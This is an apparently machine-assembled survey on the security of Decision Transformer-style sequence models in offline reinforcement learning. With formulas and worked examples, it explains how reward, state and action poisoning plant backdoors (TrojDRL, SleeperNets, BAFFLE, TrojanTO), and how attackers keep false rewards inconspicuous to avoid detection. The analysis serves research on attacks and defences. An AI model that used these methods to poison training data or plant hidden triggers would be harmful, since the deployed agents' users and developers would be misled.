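# Security of return-conditioned sequence models in reinforcement learning, and what carries over from value-based agents

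## How the two kinds of agent learn, and where an attacker can interfere

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that trains an agent, such as a program that steers a simulated robot, to make sequences of decisions. At each step, the agent receives a description of its situation (the state), outputs an action, and gets back a number (the reward) and the next state. One run from start to finish is an episode, and the sum of its rewards is its return. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy, and training usually aims for a policy with a high average return.

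Training changes most agents in whatever direction brings more reward. Most attacks on them falsify the reward, which lets the attacker steer the training. Around 2019 Jürgen Schmidhuber and others proposed making reward an input to the agent instead of its objective, and in 2021 researchers applied the idea to the transformer, the type of neural network behind modern language models. The resulting *return-conditioned sequence model* (or "sequence model") is trained by supervised learning, which means fitting recorded examples. It predicts the next action in the record from the recent history and the return that followed in that episode. A user who then requests a high return gets the kind of action that went with high returns in the data. It is not obvious which of the older attacks and defences still work when reward is an input.

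### What reward does in value-based and policy-gradient agents

Sequence models belong to offline reinforcement learning, in which the learner trains on a fixed dataset of past episodes without acting in the environment. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, compares the learner to an analyst who has a log but had no say in the choices that produced it. This weakens security because the learner cannot repeat an action to check a recorded reward that looks odd, as an online learner could.

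A value-based agent estimates how much future reward each action leads to and prefers the action with the highest estimate. In Q-learning, the standard example, Q(s, a) is the estimated return after taking action a in state s, and each observed step changes it as follows:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here r is the reward, s′ is the next state, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available there. The discount γ, usually just below 1, makes later rewards count for less, and α sets the step size. The bracket is the difference between the old estimate and a new one computed from the reward and the best estimate at the next state. If an attacker adds 10 to the reward of one bad action in one state, the estimate for that action rises by up to 10 and may exceed the estimates for the alternatives, making the agent prefer it. Estimates for earlier states then rise too,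 because they are updated using the inflated maximum.

A policy-gradient agent skips the estimates and adjusts its action probabilities directly:

θ ← θ + α Rₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ; θ)

The symbol θ stands for the network's parameters, π(aₜ | sₜ; θ) for the probability of the action that the agent took at step t, and Rₜ for the return, meaning the rewards from that step to the end of the episode. The gradient ∇ gives the direction of parameter change that makes the action more likely. The return sets how far the parameters move, and a negative return reverses the direction. A falsified reward therefore directly makes the wrong action more probable. Actor-critic agents combine the two rules by replacing Rₜ with a learned value estimate.

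### The Decision Transformer, step by step

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Decision Transformer*, use neither rule. They first compute, for every step in the dataset, the *return-to-go*: the sum of rewards from that step to the end of the episode, with no discount. An episode with rewards 2, 0, 3 and 1 has returns-to-go of 6, 4, 4 and 1. The episode then becomes one long sequence in which each step contributes three tokens (units of input), always in the same order:

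R₁, s₁, a₁, R₂, s₂, a₂, …

The order matters because the transformer's output at each position can depend only on that position and earlier ones. The model predicts each action at the position of the state just before it, where the return-to-go and the state are available but the action is not. A mechanism called attention computes how much weight each earlier token gets.

The model's input holds only the last K steps, called the *context window*. Chen and colleagues set K to 20 for simulated walking robots and to 30 or 50 for Atari games. An altered state therefore stays in the input for K − 1 more steps, whereas it is gone after one step if the agent acts only on the current state.

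Training minimises the gap between the recorded action aₜ and the predicted action âₜ. For continuous actions, such as the torque on a joint, the loss is the mean squared error over the window:

L = (1/K) Σ (aₜ − âₜ)²

For discrete actions, such as buttons on a game controller, the squared error is replaced by cross-entropy, which penalizes the model for giving the recorded action a low probability. Neither formula includes reward. Chen and colleagues also tried training the model to predict states and returns-to-go, but found no improvement.

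At deployment the true return-to-go is not yet known, so the user supplies a *target return* in its place. The model outputs an action, and the environment returns a reward and a new state. The program subtracts the reward from the target, appends the new values to the sequence, drops entries older than K steps, and repeats until the episode ends. If the target is 6 and the first reward is 2, the next target is 4.

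A false reward in the training data has a peculiar effect here. Changing the 3 in the example to 13 turns the returns-to-go into 16, 14, 14 and 1, but the four recorded actions stay as they were. The model learns the same actions under different requests. Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, give the general form for a model with unlimited data:

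π(a | s, g) = β(a | s) × P(g | s, a) / P(g | s)

The left side is the probability of action a in state s when the user requests return g. On the right, β is the policy that produced the data, and the fraction raises or lowers its probabilities according to how often each action led to that return. If an action never occurs in a state, β is zero there, and the action's probability stays zero whatever the rewards are. By changing rewards, an attacker can only relabel bad behaviour already in the dataset, so that the model produces it when the user requests a high return. Real networks generalise between states, which makes this limit somewhat less strict. Chen and colleagues end their paper by warning that nefarious reward design, or data from questionable sources, could produce unintended behaviour in a model that conditions on returns.

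### Relatives of the Decision Transformer

*Graph Decision Transformer* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2023) represents the input as a graph with arrows from each token to the tokens it influences, such as from a state and an action to the next state. It uses these links when computing the attention weights. Training and deployment are the same as in the Decision Transformer.

*Decision ConvFormer* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2023) replaces attention with three small convolution filters, one each for returns-to-go, states and actions. Each filter mixes a token only with its near neighbours in time. The input sequence, the loss and the subtraction of rewards stay the same.

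The Trajectory Transformer (Janner, Li and Levine, 2021) predicts states and rewards as well as actions. It chooses actions by beam search, which extends several candidate futures step by step and keeps the most promising. Brandfonbrener and colleagues place it outside the return-conditioned family because it plans in this way.

Security findings about the other models may not hold for the Trajectory Transformer, because its search ranks futures by predicted reward and a falsified reward could again directly affect which action it chooses. The abbreviation GDT is ambiguous, since *DT-JEPA* (2026) uses it for the Generalized Decision Transformer, a different model that can condition on future states and other statistics of an episode as well as on returns.

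### How much is due to the return, and how much to the transformer

Most of the evidence on these models comes from D4RL, a public benchmark of offline datasets. In its locomotion tasks (HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d), a simulated body must run or hop forward. The "medium" datasets hold a million steps from a policy about a third as good as an expert, "medium-replay" holds the training history of an agent trained up to that level, and "medium-expert" adds a million expert steps to the medium data. Other datasets record random behaviour. In AntMaze, a four-legged robot is rewarded only when it reaches a goal in a maze. In Franka Kitchen, a robot arm learns chores from human demonstrations, and in Pen, a simulated hand manipulates a pen. Scores are scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and an expert gets 100, and they can exceed 100.

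In an experiment on Hopper, Chen and colleagues moved all the reward of each episode to its last step. On medium-expert data, the Decision Transformer scored 107.3, against 107.6 with ordinary rewards. Conservative Q-Learning (CQL), a value-based method for offline data that deliberately keeps its estimates low, fell from 111.0 to 9.0. On the other two Hopper datasets, the Decision Transformer lost between four and seven points and CQL again collapsed. Each episode kept its true total reward, so this was not an attack, but the results suggest that the timing of rewards within an episode, on which Q-learning depends heavily, matters little to a sequence model.

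On the locomotion and AntMaze tasks in *RvS* (Emmons, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2021), a large part of the Decision Transformer's performance evidently comes from conditioning on return and very little from attention. *RvS* compared it with a plain network of two hidden layers that receives only the current state and the desired average reward. The small network averaged 54.7 on the locomotion datasets against the Decision Transformer's 57.0, and 25.6 against 19.8 on AntMaze. The AntMaze comparison is a little unfair, because Emmons and colleagues tuned their own network and ran the Decision Transformer with default settings. When they varied the target on a Walker2d dataset that mixes medium and expert episodes, the small network reached either the medium or the expert level of return, and nothing between. Return conditioning there works much like picking out a subset of the data and imitating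 it.

History does matter in some environments, such as Atari games. When Chen and colleagues removed the Decision Transformer's history by setting K = 1, its score fell from 267.5 to 73.9 on Breakout and from 106.1 to 2.5 on Pong (100 is a professional player's score). Attention may not be the best way to use that history. Kim and colleagues report a 39% improvement over the Decision Transformer on Atari with filters that, by default, span only the current and previous steps.

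This gives a rough way to identify the cause of a security weakness. If a two-layer, return-conditioned network has the same weakness as the Decision Transformer, the cause cannot be attention or a long memory. A weakness that disappears when K = 1 probably involves the context window.

### When a high return was only luck

Return conditioning also has a failure that no attacker needs to create. Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, built a gambling task with three actions. One always pays 1. The other two are gambles that lose on average, but one of them, with an average of −2.5, sometimes pays exactly 1. Among the recorded episodes that earned 1, a third took that gamble. A model that imitates those episodes will gamble a third of the time too, for an average return of −2.5 × 1/3 + 1 × 2/3 = −0.17. More data does not help, since the lost gambles have a different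 return and never turn up under this request. In the experiment the Decision Transformer's best average was −0.02, while CQL reached the maximum of 1.0. (Value-based learning does not always win in such settings: on Connect Four against an opponent that plays partly at random, the Decision Transformer scored 0.80 and CQL 0.61.)

*Critic-Guided Decision Transformer for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) gives a starker example. One action has a 1% chance of a return of 100 and otherwise returns nothing, while another always returns 10. A model conditioned on a return of 100 chooses the first action, even though its average return is only 1.

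Brandfonbrener and colleagues worked out how far the problem reaches. For episodes of H steps with rewards between 0 and 1, the average return falls short of the requested one by at most

ε (1/α + 2) H²

where ε is the largest chance that a step departs from its normal outcome, and α is the share of episodes in the data that earned the requested return. If nothing is random, ε is zero and a suitable request gives the best possible policy, provided the data contain episodes that good. With a little randomness the guarantee weakens quickly. For 1,000 steps and α = 0.1, it says something useful only if ε is below about 1 in 12,000. The bound is a worst case and practice may be kinder. Even in deterministic settings, they show, sequence models cannot in general stitch the good parts of several mediocre episodes into a better one, which value-based methods can.

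This theorem assumes that the request falls by exactly the reward earned at each step, which the subtraction in the deployment loop ensures only while the reward readings are accurate. An attacker who could falsify those readings would therefore break the assumption. The theorem also implies that when α is small, few episodes determine what the model does under that request, so an attacker who could add a few episodes with that return to the training data might have a disproportionate influence on that behavior. This possible influence is an inference from the mathematics, and only experiments with poisoned data can confirm it.

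D4RL locomotion and Atari are close to deterministic, as Paster and colleagues point out, so attack results on them come from conditions that suit sequence models. In a noisier environment, a model conditioned on a high return may choose a strange action with poor expected return just because that action was sometimes followed by a lucky outcome in the training data. A defender could not treat such an action as proof of tampering.

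### Backdoors and the moments of attack

Some attacks corrupt the training data until performance drops everywhere. Others plant a *backdoor*, hidden behaviour that appears only when the agent's observation contains a chosen pattern, the *trigger*, such as a particular shift in a few sensor readings. Without the trigger the agent performs normally, so ordinary testing will usually miss the backdoor.

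*TrojanTO* (Dai, Ma and colleagues, 2025), which calls sequence models "trajectory optimization models", distinguishes two levels of backdoor. An action-level backdoor forces the agent to output one specific action, the *target action*, such as full torque on every joint. A policy-level backdoor makes the agent pursue another objective, usually a low return, through any actions that achieve it while the trigger is present. Action-level backdoors are harder to build when actions are continuous, because the attacker has to make the agent output a precise list of numbers. They are also more flexible, because a single wrong action at a critical moment can do irreversible damage.

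Dai and colleagues also sort attacks by when the attacker intervenes:

- **Before training**, the attacker poisons the dataset. This takes no access to the victim's computers, only a way to contribute data, but the attacker has no control over the training that follows. BAFFLE, a policy-level attack by Gong and colleagues, is of this type.
- **During training**, the attacker alters what the agent receives while it learns, typically the reward. This requires privileged access to the training process and is common in research on online agents.
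- **After training**, the attacker modifies the weights of a finished model and passes it on to users. TrojanTO does this with a small number of trajectories and without the original dataset.

In every case the attacker must also be able to place the trigger in the observation at deployment.

In offline learning, the first two moments are hard to separate. The rewards are already in the dataset, so changing them inside the training loop has much the same effect as changing the file. Dai and colleagues argue that the third moment is the most realistic for sequence models, because large models cost too much to retrain. This argument is weak for the benchmark models, because the Decision Transformer that Chen and colleagues trained on D4RL locomotion has only three layers and takes little compute to retrain. The argument would be stronger if people started downloading large pretrained decision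 models as they now download language models.

### Measuring a backdoor

Dai and colleagues use three numbers. The *attack success rate* is the share of test episodes in which the model's output, at one triggered step, lies within a set tolerance of the target action in every component. That is a strict standard. If each of six joints lands within the tolerance nine times in ten, independently of the others, all six do so only about half the time. *Benign task performance* is the backdoored model's return without the trigger, divided by the clean model's return and averaged over episodes. The *combined score* is the harmonic mean of the two, which stays low unless both are high:

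combined score = 2 × success × benign / (success + benign)

Suppose a model's triggered output hits the target in 90 of 100 episodes, and its return without the trigger is 1,800 in every episode, compared with 3,000 for the clean model. Its attack success rate is 0.90, its benign task performance is 0.60 and its combined score is 0.72. If a second run of the same attack succeeds in only 30 episodes but does not reduce performance, its combined score is 0.46. Dai and colleagues compute the score for each run and then average the scores, which gives 0.59. Averaging attack success and benign performance first would give 0.69, so readers cannot check a published combined score against the published averages.

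The success rate measures an attack's precision at a single step, not the forced action's effect on the rest of the episode. An attack with a rate near 1 may therefore reduce a stable robot's return very little.

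## Poisoned rewards

Most action-level backdoors in value-based and policy-gradient agents depend on false rewards. The attacker inserts a trigger into a few training steps and changes the reward for those steps. *Unidoor* (Ma, Du and colleagues, 2025) treats this altered reward function as the distinguishing feature of action-level backdoors. The method probably works less well on sequence models, because they do not maximise reward, but the published evidence for this is weaker than it looks, and some newer sequence models learn from reward again.

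### How a false reward plants a backdoor

In *TrojDRL*, Kiourti, Wardega and colleagues (2019) presented what they believed to be the first attack of this kind on deep reinforcement learning. They attacked actor-critic agents learning six Atari games. At intervals during training, the attacker stamps a small patch onto the game screen. The attacker then sets the reward for that step to +1 if the agent takes the target action and −1 if it takes any other. Rewards on unstamped screens are unchanged, so the agent still learns the game.

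The −1 matters as much as the +1. An actor-critic agent makes an action more likely when its return beats the average for that state, and the size of the difference is called the advantage:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

V(s) is the average of Q(s, a) over the actions the agent currently takes. If every action on a stamped screen earned +1, V would rise together with Q, the advantage would be close to zero, and training would not favor the target action. If instead the target action earns +1 and three other equally likely actions earn −1, then, ignoring later rewards, V is −0.5. The target action has an advantage of 1.5 and the others have −0.5, so each update makes the target action more likely.

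Kiourti and colleagues consider two attackers, both of which can change states and rewards. The strong attacker can also overwrite the agent's actions. It forces the target action on half of the stamped screens and some other action on the rest, so that both rewards occur often. The weak attacker has to wait until the agent happens to try the target action, which works with an online agent because it explores. A fixed dataset gains no new actions, so if the target action is missing from it, this attacker cannot reward it.

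The targeted attack needed as few as 20,000 poisoned states out of 80 million, or 0.025%. Without the patch, the poisoned agents played about as well as normal ones.

### When later rewards outweigh the false one

A fixed bonus for the target action fails when another action leads to enough later reward to outweigh it. Suppose the discount is 0.9 and, on a triggered screen, the poisoned reward is 1 for the target action and −1 for another action. If the target action leads to a state worth 0 and the other leads to a state worth 5, the target action is worth 1 and the other is worth −1 + 0.9 × 5 = 3.5, so the agent takes the other action despite the trigger.

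Rathbun, Amato and Oprea (2024), in *SleeperNets*, prove that fixed rewards can fail in this way, and that they can also spoil normal behaviour. If triggered steps pay a bonus, a slow route through many of them may come to look better than a fast one, and the victim will notice the drop in performance. Their remedy is to make the false reward depend on what follows. On a triggered step it becomes

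r′ = 1[a = a⁺] − γ V(s′)

The first term is 1 for the target action a⁺ and 0 for any other, and V(s′) is the value of the next state. When the learner adds its usual γ V(s′), it cancels the γ V(s′) subtracted in the reward. In the example, the target action is still worth 1, but the alternative is now worth 0 − 4.5 + 4.5 = 0. The attacker also corrects the reward for the step just before the trigger so that earlier states keep their original values.

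Rathbun and colleagues prove that the best policy under these rewards always takes the target action when triggered and otherwise solves the original task. The proof uses exact values, but a real attacker has to estimate them from the rewards in a finished episode, which is why SleeperNets edits episodes after they end.

SleeperNets reached a 100% success rate in all six environments tested, against agents trained with PPO, a widely used policy-gradient method. The poisoned agents kept at least 96.5% of the clean agent's return. The version of TrojDRL that does not change actions reached only 73.0% on car racing and 57.2% on merging into highway traffic, but 99.8% on the Atari game Breakout, which suggests that Atari games are easy to attack.

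It is less clear that cancelling future value explains the gain. On the highway task, Rathbun and colleagues switched off that part of the formula, and SleeperNets still came close to 100%, while TrojDRL reached 57% with a false reward twice as large. Editing finished episodes and correcting the preceding step seem to account for most of the gain on that task.

The formula can also expose the attacker, because the false rewards can become arbitrarily large and a victim who looks for outliers may find them. In *Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks against Reinforcement Learning*, Rathbun, Oprea and Amato (2025) say that earlier attacks stop working once rewards must stay within the environment's natural limits. This is a fairer criticism of SleeperNets than of TrojDRL, whose ±1 rewards lie within the normalised range it assumes. Rathbun and colleagues report that their own attack reaches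 a 100% success rate in several environments under that restriction.

*Toward Subspace-Perturbed Trajectory-Aware Backdoor Attacks in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (ICML 2026) introduced SpecDRL, which also tries to keep the reward changes inconspicuous. It hides the trigger in the parts of the state to which the agent is least sensitive. It then poisons the most influential steps, as measured by their return-to-go and the size of their temporal-difference error (the bracketed term in the Q-learning update). The false rewards keep the value estimates consistent within a set tolerance and limit the change in total return. The attack almost always succeeded on 12 Atari games, but this is weak evidence about harder tasks, since TrojDRL already reached 98% or more on both Atari games in the SleeperNets comparison. Using the return-to-go to choose which steps to poison does not make SpecDRL an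 attack on return-conditioned models.

Some backdoors in this family work without false rewards. In *Beware Untrusted Simulators*, Rathbun, Lin and colleagues (2026) implant action-level backdoors by changing how a simulator behaves, without changing the rewards.

### Reward poisoning in a fixed dataset

An attacker can poison offline learning by editing the reward column of the dataset before training starts. Usually there is no trigger, and the aim is to make the agent learn a worse policy or one the attacker has chosen. *Defense Against Reward Poisoning Attacks in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) formalizes the problem for an attacker who knows the environment completely and seeks the reward function closest to the true one under which the attacker's policy is the only optimal policy. *COPA* (2022) traces the idea to work from 2019, including Huang and Zhu's analysis of the conditions under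 which reward poisoning succeeds against a Q-learning agent.

*Universal Black-Box Reward Poisoning Attack against Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Gumaste and Singh, 2024) assumes the attacker knows much less. The attacker has the dataset but does not know which algorithm the victim will use. The attacker first trains a bad policy on the data with all reward signs reversed, and then trains several good policies. The attacker then raises the rewards for recorded actions that resemble the bad policy's choices and lowers them for actions that resemble the good policies' choices. A learner that trusts these rewards will rank the bad policy above the good ones.

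Xu and colleagues ran the attack on six pairings of a D4RL dataset with a learning algorithm. The six scores summed to 488.4 without the attack and 331.4 with it. Flipping the signs of 30% of the rewards at random, which needs the same budget, lowered the sum only to 414.3. The damage varied a lot across pairings. On Walker2d medium-replay, the score of Implicit Q-Learning (IQL), a value-based method, fell from 80.2 to 31.9. On HalfCheetah medium-expert, the score of TD3+BC, an actor-critic method with an added imitation term, fell only from 91.0 to 76.2. On HalfCheetah medium-replay, an older attack that Xu and colleagues adapted from online learning did more damage than theirs, lowering the score to 1.7 rather than 37.8.

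"Universal" in the title means that the theory covers algorithms that come close to the best policy the dataset supports, as judged by the rewards in it. Xu and colleagues deliberately exclude learners that are not driven by reward, because false rewards could not mislead such learners. Their experiments used IQL, CQL, TD3+BC and the similar methods AWAC and ReBRAC, but no sequence model.

A Decision Transformer fits the assumption only in part. If the data contain complete good episodes and little randomness, requesting a high return produces behaviour close to the best episodes. False rewards that reverse the ranking of whole episodes should then make the model imitate the wrong ones. But the attack edits rewards action by action, and a sequence model receives only sums of rewards, so the increases and cuts partly cancel in an episode that mixes good and bad actions. The attack would therefore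 probably do the most harm in data such as medium-expert, where whole episodes are either mediocre or good.

### A worked example

A constructed example shows where the two kinds of learner differ. In this example, a state contains the trigger and the episode ends after one action, so the return equals the reward. The dataset has 100 records of this state. In 90 of them, the agent took a good action and received a reward of 1. In the other 10, it took the target action and received a reward of 0. The attacker changes the reward in those 10 records from 0 to 2.

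A Q-learner averages the rewards for each action. It now estimates 1 for the good action and 2 for the target action, so it picks the target action.

An ideal return-conditioned model looks up the records with the requested return and copies their actions. If the user requests a return of 1, it finds 90 records, all with the good action, and outputs that action. If the user requests a return of 2, it finds the ten edited records and outputs the target action. The table below adds four more cases.

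| What the attacker changes | Q-learner picks | Table, request of 1 | Table, request of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | good action | good action | no matching record |
| Target action's reward to 2 | target action | good action | target action |
| Target action's reward to 1 | tie | good action 90%, target action 10% | no matching record |
| Target action's reward to 1, good action's reward to 0 | target action | target action | no matching record |
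| All action labels to the target action, no rewards | target action, if it avoids actions without records | target action | no matching record |

In the fourth row, the attacker edits only rewards, keeps them within the natural range, and still controls the model under an honest request. This takes 100 edited records instead of ten, because the attacker must also remove the good action from the records that match the request. Reward-only poisoning can therefore, in principle, plant a backdoor in a return-conditioned model, provided the target action already occurs in the triggered records.

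Whether the easier edit works depends on how the user chooses the target return. Wang and colleagues note that users often choose the highest return in the dataset. After the attack, that return is 2, so these users request the behaviour that the attacker relabelled. *Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number* (Yang and Zhang, 2026) describes very high target returns as standard practice when researchers evaluate these models. A user who knows that the task's maximum return is 1, and sets the target to 1, would get the good action. This is an easy precaution, and it does not reduce performance as long as the true maximum is known.

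Longer tasks make the attack harder. When the trigger appears, the model is conditioned on the original target return minus the rewards earned so far. The false return in the poisoned data has to be close to this number, which the attacker cannot know exactly when editing the data beforehand.

Real networks also follow the requested return less closely than a table does. Yang and Zhang gave several variants of the Decision Transformer a range of target returns and found large gaps between the requested and achieved returns. On HalfCheetah, the behaviour hardly changed with the target. A model that ignores its return input cannot distinguish the ten edited records from the other 90. It would learn to choose the good action nine times in ten or, with continuous actions and squared error, to output a blend of the two actions close to the good one. Changing the ten rewards would then make almost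 no difference.

If the attacker overwrites the 90 good labels, all 100 records contain the target action, as in the last row. In the probability formula for an ideal model, the chance that the data contain the good action is then zero, and no reward can raise it. Setting the rewards to 2, 0 or −50 changes which requested return the records match, but the target action is still the only one in the data. A network trained on these records will learn to choose it for every requested return. Rewards can still affect a Q-learner. If every record of the target action shows −50, the Q-learner estimates its value as −50 and may prefer an action with no records. If the attacker overwrites only some of the labels, the good action stays in the data and rewards affect the sequence model again.

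### How far one false reward spreads

Suppose the attacker adds Δ to the reward at step t. The return-to-go at step k includes the edited reward only if k comes no later than t:

R′ₖ = Rₖ + Δ for k ≤ t

R′ₖ = Rₖ for k > t

Editing the reward at the last step of a 1,000-step episode changes all 1,000 return labels, while editing the reward at the first step changes only one. Every affected label changes by the same amount because the Decision Transformer does not discount rewards. Labels in other episodes stay the same because their returns do not include the edited reward.

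A poisoned reward can alter many return-to-go labels while changing each only slightly. The clean Decision Transformers that Dai and colleagues trained on Hopper earn about 3,081 per episode. Adding 10 to one reward in such an episode raises its first return-to-go by 0.3%, so the episode still matches nearly the same requested returns. To pass off a poor episode as an excellent one, the attacker has to add roughly the whole difference between their returns. Adding it all at one step has the same effect on the returns-to-go at the start of the episode as spreading it over every step. A defender who looks only for outliers among single rewards could miss the spread-out changes, so it makes sense to check episode totals as well.

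In a Q-learner, a false reward in one episode can change the value estimates for steps in another. Suppose episodes A and B both pass through state X, where the agent takes a different action in each. Both actions earn a reward of 1 and end the episode. If an attacker adds 10 to the reward in A, the highest Q-value at X rises from 1 to 11. With a discount of 0.9, X then contributes 9.9 instead of 0.9 to the value estimate for the step before it. This includes the step that led to X in B, although B contains no false reward. The returns-to-go in B, which a sequence model would use, do not change.

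In a Q-learner, the effect of a poisoned reward on earlier value estimates fades with distance. With a discount of 0.99, a change of 10 shrinks to about 3.7 at 100 steps back and to almost nothing at 1,000. If the attacker lowers the reward of one action and another action in that state is just as good, the maximum value does not change, so earlier estimates stay the same.

Both pictures are approximate for a neural network. Two episodes of a simulated robot rarely pass through the same state, so much of the spread between episodes comes from the network generalizing across similar states. Sequence models also generalize this way, and the sums above do not limit the effect.

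When the SleeperNets formula is applied to returns-to-go without a discount, and the next state's value is estimated from the same episode, the false reward cancels all later rewards. The return-to-go at the triggered step becomes 1 for the target action and 0 for any other, while the correction to the preceding step is meant to leave earlier returns unchanged. The cancellation ensures that a Q-learner prefers the target action, but it would probably make the attack weak against a sequence model. On Hopper, a user would normally still be requesting a return of hundreds or thousands at the triggered step, and no triggered record would match that. This prediction follows from the arithmetic, and no experiment has tested it.

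### The reward experiment on sequence models

Dai and colleagues tested false rewards on sequence models in the study that led to TrojanTO, their attack on already trained models. They attacked the Decision Transformer, the Graph Decision Transformer and the Decision ConvFormer on Walker2d and Hopper. In the poisoned data, they replaced the rewards of the triggered steps with various preset values. They then trained each model on these data and tracked the attack success rate and the benign task performance. The curves were much the same for all the reward values. Dai and colleagues conclude that reward manipulation is unnecessary and ineffective for backdoors in these models.

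The claim that poisoned rewards are "unnecessary" is well supported, because an attacker who can write the target action into the training data gains little by adding a suitable reward. The experiment does not show that they are "ineffective". The loss on a triggered step measures the distance between the model's output and the target action, so the training label was the target action in every condition. As in the last row of the worked example, the reward then makes almost no difference to which action the model learns. Testing whether false rewards alone can plant a backdoor would require keeping the recorded actions, editing only the rewards, and evaluating the model under several target returns.

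The attack may also have had little room to improve. The target action in this experiment was the upper limit on every joint, which is the easiest kind to implant. In another test, this target gave success rates of 0.993 on Walker2d and 1.000 on Hopper, while an action of zero on every joint gave 0.110 and 0.513. No reward can much improve an attack that already succeeds nearly every time, so a harder target would have been more informative.

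Dai and colleagues also claim more generally that existing backdoor attacks, which rely on reward manipulation during training, are largely ineffective against sequence models. Their main comparison uses BAFFLE, which poisons the dataset, and IMC, which optimises the trigger and the model together, but it omits TrojDRL and SleeperNets. The general claim therefore rests mostly on the argument that the training loss contains no reward. That is true of the loss, but the argument overlooks the return-to-go, through which a false reward can still change what the model does for a given requested return.

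### Sequence models that use predicted rewards or values

The argument from the training loss also fails for models that use a learned estimate of reward or value to choose actions. After the edit in the worked example, the Trajectory Transformer would predict a reward of 2 for the target action and 1 for the good one. Its search would probably evaluate the target action, since that action appears in a tenth of the records, and would then choose it even if the user requested nothing unusual.

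Poisoned rewards have a narrower route to the policy in Wang and colleagues' Critic-Guided Decision Transformer. A separate network, the critic, learns the average and spread of the returns that followed each action in the data. The policy then trains on the usual imitation loss plus a penalty on the gap between the requested return and the critic's expected return for the predicted action. The penalty favours actions whose expected return matches the request, rather than those with the highest expected return. In the worked example, a request for a return of 1 still favours the good action, whose expected return is exactly 1, and a request for 2 favours the target action.

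The critic might even help against a sparse attack. If the attacker changes only two of the ten zeros to 2, the plain table still selects the target action when the requested return is 2. The critic would estimate an average return of 0.4 for that action, which is further from 2 than the good action's 1, so it would push the policy towards the good action. This protection could shrink in practice, because Wang and colleagues allow the critic to give more weight to better trajectories during training, which would also give more weight to falsely high returns. The critic fits recorded returns directly, so it does not carry a false reward into other episodes the way Q-learning does.

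Q-Align DT, the model in Yang and Zhang's 2026 paper, comes much closer to a Q-learner. It adds a penalty whenever a higher requested return leads to an action with a lower estimated value. Its critic learns from the following target:

y = r + γ min Q(s′, a′)

The minimum is over two copies of the critic, and a′ is the action that the policy predicts for the next state when the requested return is raised. A false reward enters through r and then spreads back to earlier states, including states in other episodes. Yang and Zhang also prove that, as the requested return grows without limit, the policy approaches the action with the highest Q, provided the data cover all actions. Real datasets rarely do, but the policy still tends towards that action. In the worked example, a plain table has no entry for a requested return of 50, whereas Q-Align DT would move towards the target action because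 the false reward has given that action the highest value.

Other variants may be more exposed still. Yang and Zhang describe three (QT, QCS and TD3-ODT) that adjust the policy directly towards actions with higher Q. The loss for QT is

‖π(s, R) − a‖² − η Q(s, π(s, R))

where the first part imitates the recorded action a and the second raises the estimated value, with η setting the balance. Methods of this kind, they report, often choose high-value actions whatever return the user requests. An honest request of 1 would then give little protection, and the outcome would depend on whether η is large enough to overcome the 90 good records. A further variant, the Q-learning Decision Transformer, uses a value function to rewrite the returns-to-go in the dataset. A false reward in one episode could in this way change the return labels of another, which cannot happen in the original Decision Transformer.

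All of this is inferred from how the models train. Dai and colleagues attacked none of these variants. Wang and colleagues evaluated the performance of their variant. Yang and Zhang did the same for theirs and also measured how closely the achieved return matched the requested one. No security test of the Trajectory Transformer or of a value-guided sequence model has been found, though one may exist. Until someone runs such a test, it would be unwise to assume that a model resists false rewards just because it has "Decision Transformer" in its name.

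## Poisoned states and actions in the training data

An attacker who can edit the rewards in a dataset can usually edit the states and action labels too. These edits threaten a sequence model more directly than reward edits do, because the model learns to output the action labels. BAFFLE, a backdoor attack on offline datasets, changes rewards, states and actions. It worked on all nine of the older algorithms in its original evaluation. Dai and colleagues later adapted it to sequence models and found that it mostly failed, but the way they adapted and scored it may explain much of that failure.

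### How BAFFLE poisons a dataset

*BAFFLE* (Gong, Yang and colleagues, 2022) considers an attacker who publishes or maintains an open dataset but has no access to the environment or the victim's training. The attacker wants a policy-level backdoor that makes the agent earn as little reward as possible.

For this the attacker has to know which actions are bad, which is harder than it sounds. Adding the trigger to a good step and cutting its reward only makes the agent less likely to repeat that action, without teaching it a worse one. Searching the data for low rewards does not help much either. A reasonably competent policy usually produced the data, so even its low-reward actions may be sensible. BAFFLE gets around this in three steps:

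1. The attacker trains a policy on the dataset with an ordinary offline algorithm, but reverses the objective so that the policy minimises its return.
2. The attacker picks recorded steps at random, feeds their states to this weak policy, and collects the bad actions that it outputs.
3. In each of these steps, the attacker adds the trigger to the state, replaces the recorded action with the bad one, and sets a high reward that still lies within the dataset's normal range.

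The first step suits offline learning. An online agent that minimises its return would make the robot fall over at once and never reach the rest of the task. A dataset collected by several policies covers many more situations, so the weak policy can learn how to fail in most of them. On HalfCheetah, the weakest policy had a return of −374, compared with 4,706 for the best clean agent.

In the third step, the attacker edits the state, the action and the reward, but apparently leaves the next state unchanged. That next state resulted from the original, better action, so a Q-learner would credit the bad action with leading to a good state as well as earning a high reward.

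### Results on nine offline algorithms

Gong and colleagues tested the attack on Hopper, HalfCheetah, Walker2d and Carla-Lane, a task in which a simulated car has to stay in its lane using camera images. They poisoned 10% of the steps in each dataset and trained nine algorithms, which they group as follows:

- **Value-based:** batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ), CQL and IQL.
- **Policy-based:** AWAC, behaviour cloning, and PLAS-P, which chooses actions in a compressed space learned from the data.
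- **Actor-critic:** BEAR, TD3+BC, and an offline version of soft actor-critic (SAC).

None of these is a sequence model. Without the trigger, the poisoning lowered returns by only 3.4% on average. When the trigger appeared for 20 consecutive steps, the average return fell by 63.2% on Hopper, 53.9% on HalfCheetah, 64.7% on Walker2d and 47.4% on the driving task. (These percentages use a scale on which the weak policy scores 0 and the best clean agent scores 1.)

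The trigger did little harm to clean agents, which lost 3.3% of their return when it appeared at every twentieth step, while poisoned agents lost 27.4%. Adding random noise to the trigger made almost no difference, and fine-tuning on clean data barely weakened the backdoor.

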